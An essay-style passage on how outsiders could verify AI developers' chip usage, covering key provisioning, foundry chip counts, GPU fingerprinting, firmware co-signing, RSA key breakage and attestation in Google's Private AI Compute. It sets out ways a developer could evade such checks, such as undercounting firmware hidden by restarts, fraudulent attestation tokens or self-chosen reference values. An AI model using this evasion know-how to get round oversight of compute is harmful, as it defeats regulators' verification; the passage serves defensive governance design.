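*Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a guide by Trippel, Munjal and other engineers at Google and Microsoft, describes three arrangements. When one company is both the vendor and the owner of the chips, it provisions the secrets, collects the public keys and manages all the infrastructure. When a vendor builds chips for a particular owner, the vendor provisions the secret and the owner certifies the chip's identity. For chips sold on the open market, the vendor does both. All three arrangements give roles only to the vendor and the owner, as you would expect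 in a guide for companies that want to protect their own chips.

Having a contractor install the keys may change less than it appears to. Titan chips already get their keys on a contractor's premises, but through Google's Scribe and registry, so the contractor provides little more than the space. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* goes further and assumes that neither the foundry nor the test contractor can be trusted with secrets. Its security model also assumes that the two don't collude to attack the step that authenticates new chips. That assumption is reasonable for a developer worried about its suppliers, but a verifier has to worry about the developer itself, which pays both contractors and could ask them to help with such an attack.

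A contractor's jurisdiction also limits who will trust it. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. US regulators might accept it as a witness to Google's production, but China probably wouldn't. Rivals would find it easier to agree on an assembly site in a third country, with staff from both sides present.

The cost of programming chips securely matters less for AI chips than for most others. In a 2020 analysis, Infineon found that doing the final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms at a subcontractor would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The rooms cost more to use, and Infineon would have had to commit to minimum quantities and full use of the capacity. It decided against the idea. An extra $3 more than doubles the cost of a $2 chip, but for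 a million AI chips it comes to $3 million, which is trivial for a company spending billions on them. Even $300 million would probably be tolerable if the alternative were chips that no outsider could check.

The risk of theft depends mostly on who generates the secrets. OpenTitan allows a machine in the factory to generate secrets and inject them into the chips. If an independent body ran that machine, it would know every device key, at least briefly, and an intruder might copy them all. Google could also fairly object that someone else could forge reports from its chips. Neither problem arises if each chip generates its own secret with a contribution from the outside body. An intruder could still steal the key that certifies new chips and use it to enroll fake ones, but the body could detect this by comparing the number of its certificates with the number of chips that had passed through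 the room.

The most convincing arrangement would therefore use the contractor's room and the chip's own generator, with an independent body in the Scribe's role. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the chip generates its key pair and then sends a certificate request to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs with them without revealing them. If the independent body owned that module, no chip could get a valid certificate without that body's consent.

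### The foundry's count

A foundry can also tell a verifier how many chips exist, which the developer can't credibly do itself because it might leave some off its list.

Suppose a foundry processes 10,000 wafers of a new TPU in one quarter, with 60 chips on each. That makes at most 600,000 chips, or 450,000 working ones if a quarter fail testing. If Google has registered only 400,000, the verifier should ask about the other 50,000, as many as the whole declared site in Iowa holds. The verifier would have no reason to ask without the foundry's figure.

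Google could reply that those 50,000 chips had also failed. The verifier would then want the test results and perhaps the rejected chips. OpenTitan's procedure helps trace chips because the factory writes an identification number into each one while it is still on the wafer and can log the number again after packaging. Any chip on the first list but not the second needs an explanation.

The foundry is a better source than the developer, even though the developer pays it. The foundry has records of the wafers it bills for, the materials it buys for them and the time it books on expensive machines. To hide 10% of an order, it would have to falsify those records too, and risk its business with every other customer. Collusion is still possible, but it would take much more work than omitting a few rows from a database.

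Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed such a count as part of a system for checking compliance with rules on AI training. Fewer than two dozen facilities could then make chips at 14 nanometers or below, the level that efficient AI training requires, and inspectors could put key machines under continuous video monitoring. Because packaging sites are less concentrated, Shavit also wanted a chain of custody from the foundry to the final owner, with the latest holder responsible for any missing chips, and a directory of who owns each chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also preferred tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centers, which may be hard to find.

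Titan chips start in a "raw" state with no features enabled, which deters wafer theft, according to Cadence. A verifier can't rely on such a lock to keep unregistered chips out of use, because the designer can unlock its own chips. Shavit mentions possible collusion between the chipmaker and the inspected company only in a footnote about firmware. When a company operates its own chips, it is both the chipmaker and the inspected company, which makes the foundry's separate count more valuable.

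A count can also include chips made in the past. A foundry could presumably work out from its records how many TPUs it has made for Google, but it is too late for anyone to observe those chips generating their keys.

### Fingerprints from physical variation

No two chips are physically identical, even when they come from the same wafer. Tiny differences in wires and transistors make some parts of one chip slightly faster than the same parts of another. A verifier could measure these differences and use them to identify a chip without relying on a key or the designer's random number generator.

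In *DRAWNAPART* (2022), Laor and colleagues used this effect to distinguish supposedly identical GPUs through a web browser. They gave each GPU short drawing tasks and timed its different units. They were concerned that websites could use such a fingerprint to track people, but it is also useful for keeping track of chips.

Tee and Happel's prototype for location checks makes a GPU's processing units race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter, and records the order in which they get there. The verifier chooses a number, called a seed, that sets which threads compete and how long each waits. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, so a cheater can't keep replaying one recorded answer.

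Researchers tested 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs with two seeds and ten runs per chip and seed, 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the registered fingerprint and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run. When they used the better match from two runs, accuracy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

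Those are good results for a first prototype, but the test covered only 24 chips. At the low end of that interval, a verifier would misidentify 750 of the 50,000 chips in Iowa, and the error rate could well rise with so many similar fingerprints to choose from. Tee and Happel also have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, change temperature or travel.

Run time is another obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of just 1% would be 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal in optical fiber to travel 2,900 km and back. A smuggler could hide the move from Johor to Shenzhen within that variation. Tee and Happel warn that an attacker might also overclock the chip or find a faster way to compute the answer.

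Fingerprints are better suited to on-site inspections, where the delay doesn't matter and the inspector only needs to check that the chip is the one that left the factory. This kind of fingerprint can't fully replace device keys, because it identifies a chip but doesn't sign anything, so it can't be used to authenticate a count of the chip's operations.

To check Google's fleet, a verifier would first need a fingerprinting program that works on TPUs, which have a different internal layout from Nvidia's GPUs. Google would know far more than the verifier about how to simulate the program's result. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that a cheater could never be sure of beating them all.

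Registration would also take factory time, because the verifier has to make the first measurements itself. If the verifier wanted a new secret seed for each month over five years, with eight runs per seed as in the prototype, each chip would spend about 23 minutes on the test equipment. The obvious place to take these measurements is at the assembly and test contractor, so the verifier would need factory access even for an identity that uses no key.

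## Who can sign and change the firmware

Even if nobody has copied a chip's device key, the chip can still report 306 hours instead of 612. The device key signs whatever figure the firmware passes to it, and whoever signs the firmware decides how it counts the hours.

Using copied device keys is still the quickest way to cheat, because it needs nobody's approval. But an honest factory can prevent the copying, whereas the firmware signing key stays powerful for the life of the chip. A copied device key can also forge reports from only one chip, while one signed firmware update can change the count on all 50,000 TPUs in Iowa overnight. And if firmware can trigger signing with the device key, whoever holds the firmware signing key can approve firmware that gets a genuine signature on any statement.

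### How Titan checks firmware

Titan sits between a processor and the memory chip that stores its start-up firmware, so it can read every byte before the processor runs any of it. Google lists machine learning accelerators among the chips it might pair with Titan. With a TPU, the start-up would go like this:

1. Titan holds the TPU in reset while it runs its own boot code from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture.
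2. The boot code tests Titan's memory for tampering, checks Google's signature on Titan's firmware, and mixes the identity of that firmware into the keys Titan derives.
3. Titan's firmware starts and checks Google's signature on the TPU's firmware. The TPU can't read its firmware until the check succeeds.
4. Titan releases the TPU from reset.
5. The TPU's firmware may load more software, and it can hash each new piece and send the hash to Titan.

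A dishonest signer could cheat in either chip's firmware. The TPU's firmware would contain the hour counter, so a bad version could skip every second hour. Titan's firmware checks the TPU's, so a bad version could report the approved hash no matter what the TPU was running. The boot code beneath Titan's firmware would still record the change. A verifier therefore needs reference values for both chips' firmware.

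Google keeps the key that signs Titan's firmware in an offline hardware security module, and using it requires a quorum of authorized people. Like Google's other multi-person approvals, this stops a rogue engineer but not the company. An outsider could hold one of the shares, though the value of that safeguard would depend on the voting rules.

Each signed version of Titan's firmware carries a security version number, which Google raises when it fixes a vulnerability. According to Google Cloud, Titan ties its keys to that number. If version 8 fixes a vulnerability in version 7, version 8 firmware can get the keys for version 8 and all lower versions, but version 7 firmware can't get the version 8 key. Google then issues every machine new credentials that only the version 8 key can decrypt. A machine still on version 7 can't use them, so it can't join its cluster and gets no work until Google's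 systems repair it.

This is already close to an operating license, with Google as the issuer. A verifier could use the same mechanism and accept only usage reports signed with the version 8 key, which would stop Google from going back to version 7 and exploiting its hole to alter the count. But whoever signs the firmware chooses its version number, so firmware that undercounts could be released as version 9. Version 9 can also get the version 8 key, so it might be able to sign reports as version 8. Mixing the firmware's identity into the keys may prevent that, but whether it does depends on the details of a key hierarchy that Google designed.

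### Two signatures from one company

Caliptra requires two signatures on its firmware. The vendor that makes the chip signs to confirm the firmware is genuine, and the owner that runs the chip signs to authorize the update. According to CHIPS Alliance, the chip first hashes the vendor's list of public keys, compares the result with a hash in its fuses, and checks that the key in use hasn't been revoked. It compares the owner's keys with another hash in the fuses. Then it checks both signatures, the hash of each part of the firmware, and the version number. If any check fails, the firmware doesn't run.

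This is a real safeguard when a cloud company buys its chips, because the vendor can't impose firmware the owner hasn't approved and the owner can't substitute its own. When Google runs a TPU it designed, it is both vendor and owner. It could require signatures from two teams that keep their keys in different buildings, which would hinder a rogue engineer but give an outsider no more assurance than a single Google signature.

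An outside verifier could still use the owner's slot, without any new circuitry. If the verifier burned the hash of its own public key into the owner fuses before the chips left the provisioning room, the chips would not run Caliptra firmware without the verifier's signature. Each chip includes a hash of the owner's key in its attestation, so the verifier could later confirm that its key was still in force.

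The two signatures cover only Caliptra's own firmware, though. When Caliptra manages the whole chip's start-up, it checks the other firmware against a signed list, using keys that come with its own firmware, so the outsider would also need some control over that list. In its simpler mode, Caliptra records the hashes of the other firmware, but the rest of the chip controls what runs.

Operators can also replace Caliptra's firmware without restarting the machine, so a chip that reports approved firmware on November 30 may have run something else on November 12. Caliptra keeps a running hash to expose such changes. At each change, it hashes the previous value together with the new firmware's hash, so updating from version A to B to C gives a different result from updating directly from A to C. The operator supplies a log of the changes, and the verifier repeats the calculation to check whether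 the log is complete.

That record resets each time the chip powers on. Google could run firmware that undercounts for three weeks, cut the power, start the approved version and send a report that shows no trace of the earlier firmware. To catch this, the verifier would have to request reports at unpredictable times and ask about every restart.

### A required second signature

If every chip required an outsider's signature on its firmware, firmware that undercounts could not run without that outsider's approval. No other option here takes effect before the firmware runs. *Part II* of the FlexHEG series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that the security processor accept an update only if enough members of a pre-specified group authorize it. Different kinds of update could need approval from different members. An update could also change the rules for accepting later ones, which needs care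 because one bad approval could remove the outsider from the process altogether.

Petrie and Aarne also warn that someone with physical access can get past some secure boot checks by disturbing the chip's voltage at the moment it verifies the signature. Google has physical access to all its TPUs, but it would have to do this to 50,000 of them every time they start, and the chips might still report the hash of the unapproved firmware.

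Urgent patches are the harder problem. Suppose researchers tell Google on a Friday that a flaw in TPU firmware lets one cloud customer read another's data. Google has a fix that night but can't install it without the outside signature. If the signer's staff come back on Monday, customers are exposed all weekend unless Google shuts the machines down. If the signer is on call and approves within an hour, nobody has had time to read the fix, and Google could have slipped in a change that causes undercounting.

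Provisional approval looks like a workable compromise. The outsider signs the firmware immediately, reviews it within a week, and then rejects reports from that version unless the firmware has passed. The example chip ran for about 20 hours a day, so even firmware that counted nothing would hide at most about 143 hours of use in that week, or 2% of a year's use. The agreement would also have to limit how many emergencies Google could declare.

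### A public log

A public log gives the outsider less power but lets the developer update firmware faster. Before using each firmware version, Google would have to publish its hash in a list that allows new entries but no deletions, as it already does for some of its server software. If the chip enforces this rule, its designer has to build in the log operator's public key. The verifier can instead enforce it by rejecting any report whose hash is missing from the log, which also works with existing chips that can attest.

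The web has relied on such logs for years. Certificate Transparency logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and anyone can search them for mistakes. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, quotes an account of badkeys, an open-source project that collected keys from these logs and other public sources. The project found a pattern of weak keys in certificates issued to Yahoo and Verizon, among others, without access to either company's systems. The logs did not prevent the fault, and the certificates had already expired by the time it was found.

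A firmware log would have the same weakness, because the entry for the undercounting version would look like all the others. But Google could no longer show inspectors one version and run another in Iowa, or later deny that a version had existed. If it also had to deposit a sealed copy of every version, inspectors could read a suspicious one years later.

In the Friday emergency, the log would delay Google by a few minutes, because Google would add the hash, install the fix and leave the review for later. It would probably want to hold back the source code until every machine had the fix, because the code could show attackers where the flaw was. In the meantime, a dishonest version could run freely, and nothing would limit the damage until someone read the source code.

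### Reading the source and rebuilding it

An inspector has to read a firmware version's source code, the text that programmers write, to know what it does. But the chip runs a binary, the machine code that a compiler produces from that text. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. The inspector can then hash that binary and compare the result with the hash in the chip's report.

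A mismatch may be harmless, because build tools often insert the time or folder names. Engineers have to remove these differences first. In *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, CHIPS Alliance promises repeatable build environments for firmware that works alongside Caliptra.

Some companies already pay outsiders for this kind of review. The security firm NCC Group (2023) did one for Microsoft, partly to ensure that measurements "cannot be silently dropped" from a chip's record. A verifier of Google's fleet would want the same assurance about recorded hours of use.

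Petrie and Aarne expect firmware to be harder to audit on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated security processor. For example, the source code might show that the meter reads counter 5, but only the chip's designer would know which operations that counter counts.

Rebuilding a firmware fix that arrives on a Friday might take an hour, but the time to read it depends on its size. Inspectors could go through 40 changed lines over the weekend. If the fix came inside a new release with thousands of changed files, they would have to let it through unread or hold it back.

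### What happened when Britain inspected Huawei's code

Britain spent a decade inspecting source code from Huawei, a supplier it did not fully trust. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for UK telecoms networks. It had 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. Huawei indirectly owned the center, but the center's permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired its oversight board.

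The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) first tried to match source code to Huawei's binaries in 2011, and failed. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), a team at Huawei's headquarters had extracted only the code for features that UK operators had bought, so the center lacked some of what went into the binaries. Huawei promised the full code and build tools in December 2016. The Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covered 2017–18, gave "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks to national security. A year later, Huawei still couldn't prove that the reviewed code was the code in its equipment, partly because its development process was so complex and antiquated, according to Fortune (2019).

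By the end of 2019, the center had verified eight product builds. In 2020, Huawei again supplied eight builds that met the standard, and it promised that every official UK release of its carrier products would meet it from that December. Matching works, but getting from the first attempt to eight builds took about eight years. Even then, the board complained that each match was a "bespoke project" and not a normal product of Huawei's build process.

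Having many versions to check made the work harder. In 2019, Britain's four operators were using five versions of one 5G base station, and the patches were so large that the center had to analyze separate code for each operator. TPU firmware should be easier to analyze, since Google could run one version across its fleet and the code is presumably much smaller.

Huawei's patches also needed inspection, because they could introduce new weaknesses. In 2019 the center found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed-line access equipment. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that switched off other protections. The board attributed this to poor engineering.

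The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. That was favorable evidence about Huawei's motives, but it gives a verifier little reassurance, because a deliberate flaw would be easy to hide among so many accidental ones.

Ernst & Young audited the center's independence every year and was broadly satisfied, but the hardware arrived late for six of the nine requests the center made in 2020. Huawei's letter giving the center's managing director authority over its money and staff also lapsed that December before a new one arrived. The board concluded that the late deliveries had done no harm and that Huawei had since corrected the problem with the letter. An inspection body for Google's fleet would be safer with its own budget and a legal right to whatever it asked for.

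A more basic difference is that Huawei sold its equipment to operators, who could show the NCSC what they had installed, while Google keeps its TPUs in its own buildings. Inspectors could learn what was installed from the hash in a chip's report, but only if they trusted the root of trust that produced it. Britain could also tell its operators to stop buying from Huawei, as it did for some products in 2020, whereas Google doesn't need a customer's permission to use its own chips. The NCSC warned that other countries could not simply "transplant" the arrangement, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*.

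### Revoking a key

Firmware signing keys can leak even when their holders are honest, so chips need a way to stop accepting them. Caliptra's fuses commit each chip to a list of vendor keys, with up to four for ECDSA, a widely used signature method. Burning a fuse permanently revokes a key, and nobody can add a replacement to the list after manufacture.

Old firmware can be as dangerous as a leaked key, so Caliptra rejects any firmware whose version number is below a counter in its fuses, even if the signature is valid. The counter must be able to reach at least 64, enough for one increase a month for about five years. A separate fuse can turn this protection off, but the chip's attestation covers that setting, so a verifier would know if the protection was off.

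The specification lets the chip's designer decide who may burn these fuses. Google could revoke a leaked key across its fleet quickly, or delay the revocation and keep using old firmware. A verifier can respond without controlling the fuses by deleting the old firmware's hash from the reference values and rejecting any report that contains that hash.

An outside co-signer also has to plan for leaks. If Google obtained the outsider's key, it would again control both signatures. The outsider should therefore put spare keys on its list from the start. Otherwise, a leak would force it to choose between relying on a stolen key and blocking all further updates.

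### When the algorithm wears out

Even if a secret key never leaks, someone may be able to calculate it. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the secret key. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's Claude model to help factor an 896-bit challenge number, and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or about 1,100 GPUs running nonstop, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The previous record, 862 bits, was 16 days old (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Earlier that month, McPherrin (2026) had judged in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* that a government or another organization with enough computers might be able to factor a 1024-bit key.

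The largest AI developers may have enough computers to break a 1024-bit RSA key. If a regulator's public key in Google's TPUs were that size, Google might be able to use part of the regulated fleet to calculate the secret key, then sign its own operating licenses.

Forging an RSA signature can take less computing than factoring the key. Schneier describes researchers who forged 1024-bit RSA signatures with 1,380 core-years, though the attack works only on signatures without the usual padding. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents at Google DeepMind have since reduced the computing needed for both forgery and factoring at that size. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

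Software makers can withdraw a weak key. In March 1999, the Netscape browser included a 512-bit key from E-Certify, a Canadian company. Researchers factored another 512-bit number later that year, and Netscape removed the key in 2002. McPherrin describes breaking it on a desktop computer, long after it had stopped mattering. If the only copy of a public key is in a chip's read-only memory, no update can remove it, and anyone who breaks it can sign firmware that the chip will accept for as long as it is in use.

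Current designs use much stronger keys. One OpenTitan specification, kept by Google's Open Se Cura project, calls for 3072-bit RSA. But a large quantum computer could break ECDSA and RSA of any practical size. According to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*, NIST, the US standards agency, plans to deprecate 2048-bit RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035. Chips that Google installs now could still be running in 2030.

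Designers hedge by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger has to break both. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes pairing ECDSA with SLH-DSA, whose security rests on hash functions. Caliptra can pair ECDSA with LMS, which is also hash-based, or with ML-DSA, which rests on problems about grids of points called lattices. Caliptra added ML-DSA in version 2.0, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) dates to April 2025.

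Lattice methods are newer. *Is RSA broken?* links to a panel of cryptographers' initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography. Constantin (2026) reports in *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'* that MIT's Yael Tauman Kalai says Anthropic's work won't threaten today's encryption. Even so, hash-based signatures look like the more cautious choice to pair with a key that nobody can replace.

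Each LMS key can sign only a fixed number of times, which is 2¹⁵, or 32,768, with Caliptra's settings. This is ample for firmware, but a regulator that signed a separate monthly license for each of the 50,000 TPUs in Iowa would use up a key before finishing the first month's licenses. It would need to cover many chips with one signature or use SLH-DSA, which has no such limit in practice.

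## How a chip's signed report reaches an outsider, and who vouches for it

Even if nobody has copied the device key and inspectors have read all the firmware, someone still has to judge the report of 612 hours. In attestation, the chip produces the report, a checker verifies its signature, key and firmware hash, and a relying party acts on the result, for example by adding 612 hours to Google's total for November.

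One organization can fill two of these roles. For example, a regulator with its own copies of the lists could check every report itself. It could also leave that to a specialist checker, which would send back a token, a short signed statement that the report had passed. Tokens are convenient, but a valid one proves only that the checker approved the report. If Google ran the checker, the regulator would be relying on Google's approval of reports from its own chips.

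Most attestation today serves customers who want to know what their rented machines are running. Their programs run in an enclave, an isolated part of the machine. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware encrypts an enclave's data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, so a compromised operating system can't read it. In the usual arrangement, which *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes, the customer checks the hardware's signed hash of the enclave's code before sending any data, and is therefore both the checker and the relying party.

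Google's Private AI Compute is the closest deployed example of attestation for a self-operated fleet, because it runs on Google's TPUs in Google's data centers. At launch, Google also checked the attestations itself.

### One request through Private AI Compute

Google introduced *Private AI Compute* in November 2025 so that phones could use Gemini models too large to run on them. Google promises that the user's data is "not accessible to anyone else, not even Google".

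Suppose a phone requests a summary of a week's private messages. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains how the servers prove to Google what they are running. The NCC Group review *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), describes how the phone's data reaches those servers.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Titan, the root of trust, gets its keys in the provisioning room | Google keeps the registry of public keys |
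| Start-up | The machine produces a signed record of its software, from the first replaceable code up to the operating system | Google approves the software |
| Check | Google's systems compare the record with reference values | Google keeps the values internally |
| Authorization | Borg Prime, which coordinates all the work on Google's network, gives the server a signed token that soon expires | Google holds the key that signs tokens |
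| Sending | The phone encrypts the messages so that only the holder of a certain secret key can open them | The phone has the public key, and Google's Keystore service has the secret one |
| Opening | Keystore uses the secret key for a server only if the server has a valid token | Google sets Keystore's rules |
| Answering | Servers check one another's tokens and pass the messages to a TPU, and a safety filter screens the summary on its way back | Google designs and runs the TPU |

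In the chain that Anderson and colleagues describe, Borg Prime is the checker and the phone is the relying party. The phone encrypts its messages to a key and depends on Google to let only approved servers use that key. It doesn't examine the server's hardware report itself.

Other companies have smaller roles. The servers between the phone and the TPU run in enclaves on AMD processors, so their attestation relies on AMD's hardware. Cloudflare and Fastly operate relays that hide the phone's network address from Google's servers, which process the messages. The relays can see the address but can't read the messages.

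A usage report could follow much the same route. The TPU would count 612 hours, Borg Prime would approve the machine's software record, and the regulator would receive a token signed with a Google key. This would be self-attestation, and the token would look the same if the TPU had reported 306 hours. If Google attached the signed hardware report, the regulator could repeat Borg Prime's check, but it would also need Titan's registry and the reference values, both of which Google keeps in its own systems.

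### What NCC Group examined

Google hired NCC Group to review the system, starting in the spring of 2025. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it:

- 21 on the overall architecture
- 20 on the cryptography of the attested connections
- 44 on the relays, the log of approved software, the front-end server and the rules for outgoing traffic
- 15 on the public summary

That is a serious review for a consumer product, but the 39 staff at Britain's Huawei center could have done the same amount of work in under three working days.

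The architecture review covered the TPU platform, but the consultants did not include the TPU hardware in their later detailed examination. The review excluded AMD's enclave technology, the phone apps, and the code for ALTS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's servers. The consultants did check whether the system used ALTS correctly.

Anderson and colleagues list eleven findings: three of medium risk, four of low risk and four informational. Two of the medium-risk findings would let an attacker overload a server by exhausting its memory. The third could let someone inside Google guess who sent a request, if it arrived just after a moment when only one phone authenticated. Google replied that the number of people using the system at once makes it difficult to match requests to users. One low-risk finding is that the protocol between phone and server did not record a full transcript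 of its own messages, which might permit various attacks.

For a regulator, how the consultants had to work matters more than any of these flaws. They didn't have the access to Google's deployment systems needed to test whether crashed programs leaked user data, so they watched over a shared screen while Google crashed three programs. No memory dump appeared. They also reviewed more than 370 links to other internal services from a spreadsheet Google had prepared, with time for only a light check of each. An inspector who counted TPU hours this way would be watching a demonstration by the company under inspection.

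The log of approved software had a similar problem. Google's instructions for auditors did not explain how to confirm that the keys endorsing each program were the right ones, so a program endorsed with any key would have passed. Auditors also needed Google's permission to enter its internal systems before they could use the log. It was also unclear whether the log covered every configuration file that affected security. If it did not, Google could log a usage meter that counts correctly and then use an unlogged configuration file to make it count only every second hour.

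Anderson and colleagues conclude that users get a high level of protection from malicious insiders, and that their data could reach outsiders only if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They explain that Google could do this by having Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to a modified front-end server, which would send a copy of each message elsewhere. The phrase "not even Google" is therefore a fair description of what employees can do on their own, but too strong for the company as a whole.

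### Whether the limit is unavoidable

Anderson and colleagues call this power "logically unavoidable" because a TPU has to process the messages in readable form to summarize them, so whoever designs and builds the TPU could add a hidden channel that sends them out. They consider two mathematical ways around this. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Multi-party computation splits a task among several companies so that none of them sees the data. Both can handle simple jobs such as generating a signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. Users therefore have to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Google. Since Google has that power anyway, they see no harm in also making its Borg Prime the gatekeeper.

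The part about hardware is convincing for now. Models as large as Gemini would probably still need a speedup of many orders of magnitude to run practically on encrypted data. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) presents HEIR, Google's open-source compiler for running AI models on encrypted data, as a step toward practical use, but a compiler mainly makes such programs easier to write.

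The step from the hardware to Borg Prime is much weaker. Google would have to design a hidden channel into a TPU before manufacture, and an inspector might find it years later. But Google could issue a fraudulent token in minutes and stop using it the same day. If an outsider controlled the tokens, Google would have only the hidden channel, which is slower and riskier.

The argument also shows only that users must trust some hardware vendor, which doesn't have to be the company that runs the data center. Google fills both roles here because it uses its own chips.

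The relays in the same system are a counterexample. Anderson and colleagues say the relays would protect a user's identity even if all of Google wanted to unmask them, because Google would need Cloudflare or Fastly to cooperate. They think this is unlikely partly because the relay company would be breaking its contract with Google, but the contract is no obstacle if Google is the one asking. A court order could also compel both companies. Still, Google can't defeat a part of the system by itself when an outsider controls that part.

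NCC Group knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had left out. That level of protection may well be right for a free phone feature, but a regulator could require protections that no company would pay for voluntarily.

### From private messages to hours of use

The original reason for the limit doesn't apply to usage reports. The number of hours doesn't need to be hidden from the TPU, so processing it in readable form does no harm. The risk is that the number is false, which encryption would not prevent. Google's control of the design still matters because Google could build a TPU that undercounts.

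Outsiders have a better chance of catching a false count than a leak. A message copied from a phone may leave no trace that the phone's owner could measure. But if 50,000 TPUs ran for all of November and were reported as running for half of it, they would still have used a full month's electricity, and the foundry would still know how many chips it had made. A regulator can compare a usage report with this other evidence, so it doesn't have to trust the hardware as completely as the phone's owner does.

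The regulator's position is worse in other ways. The phone can refuse to send messages to a server that fails its check, which leaves Google with nothing to leak, but the TPUs keep running even if a regulator rejects a usage report. An operating license would change that, because the regulator could refuse to renew it.

The regulator also needs reports from the whole fleet, whereas a phone user relies only on the few servers that handle the request. Google would risk losing customers if it read their messages, but it could gain from undercounting its computing if a treaty set a limit.

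### Which promises Google has kept

At launch, Google already published the hash of each server program in a public ledger before the program handled any traffic. Google promised three further steps:

- letting experts inspect the attestation evidence from both the phone and the server
- holding more outside audits and opening more of the code to inspection
- expanding its bug bounty program, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, to cover Private AI Compute

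In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced that the system would gain a lasting memory. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google also published a new technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. That meets at least part of the promise about audits and inspection. Pogorelec writes that phones "will be able to" verify the software before they send personal data, which suggests that the inspection of attestation evidence was still incomplete. Google does not appear to have announced the bug bounty expansion.

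If phones do start verifying the software themselves, Borg Prime will no longer be the only checker. How much this helps depends on which servers the phone can check. In the 2025 design, each server vouched for the next, so a phone could check the front-end server thoroughly and still depend on Google's word about the TPU behind it.

The new memory has a similar limit. Only the user's devices will hold the keys, so Google won't be able to read the data in storage. But an enclave in Google's data center will decrypt the data whenever the model needs it, and the user will again depend on whoever checked the enclave.

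Auditors already have a method for the kind of inspection Google promised. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how they compare the hardware's signed reports with the hashes of published source code. Public logs keep copies of the reports, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day. Frequent copies would make it harder for Google to run undercounting firmware for three weeks and then restart with the approved version.

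Miller also describes a test that doesn't depend on attestation. The security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts, sent them to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs all its models in enclaves.

A regulator could adapt the idea by anonymously renting 1,000 hours of TPU time from Google's cloud and checking whether those hours appeared in the usage reports. This would be cheap and hard for Google to anticipate. But it would cover only the chips that Google rents out, and the training runs most important to a treaty are likely to be on chips it doesn't rent out.

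### Intel as the checker

Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* says cloud customers now expect continuous, remote proof that the machines are genuine and behaving correctly. Google's Confidential Space service lets several organizations combine sensitive data without showing it to one another or to Google. In June 2026, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that Confidential Space customers could now choose Intel Trust Authority, Intel's attestation service, as an independent checker.

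Three NCC Group consultants had tested this combination a year earlier, over 34 person-days. A machine in Google's cloud reported on itself using an Intel processor, Intel checked the report and issued a token, and Amazon's cloud released the customer's encrypted data only to a machine with a valid token. In *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025) found seven low-risk issues and five informational ones, and concluded that customers no longer had to trust Google implicitly.

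That conclusion seems a little generous, because Google still supplied the reference values. Intel's service downloaded them from Google's cloud and verified Google's signature before using them. Pey and colleagues warn that an insider or a state that tampered with the stored values could get altered firmware accepted. They suggest that Google require several people to approve each change, but that wouldn't restrain Google as a company either. The customer sets the reference value for its own program, though, so Google can't swap that program unnoticed.

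For usage reports, the firmware's reference values matter most. If Google signed firmware that undercounts usage and added its hash to the store of reference values, Intel would correctly find that the hash matched and issue a token. Although Intel is independent, its token would only confirm to the regulator that the firmware matched a value Google had chosen, not that it counted usage accurately. An outside checker is much more useful when an outsider also approves the reference values.

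### What a customer can check alone

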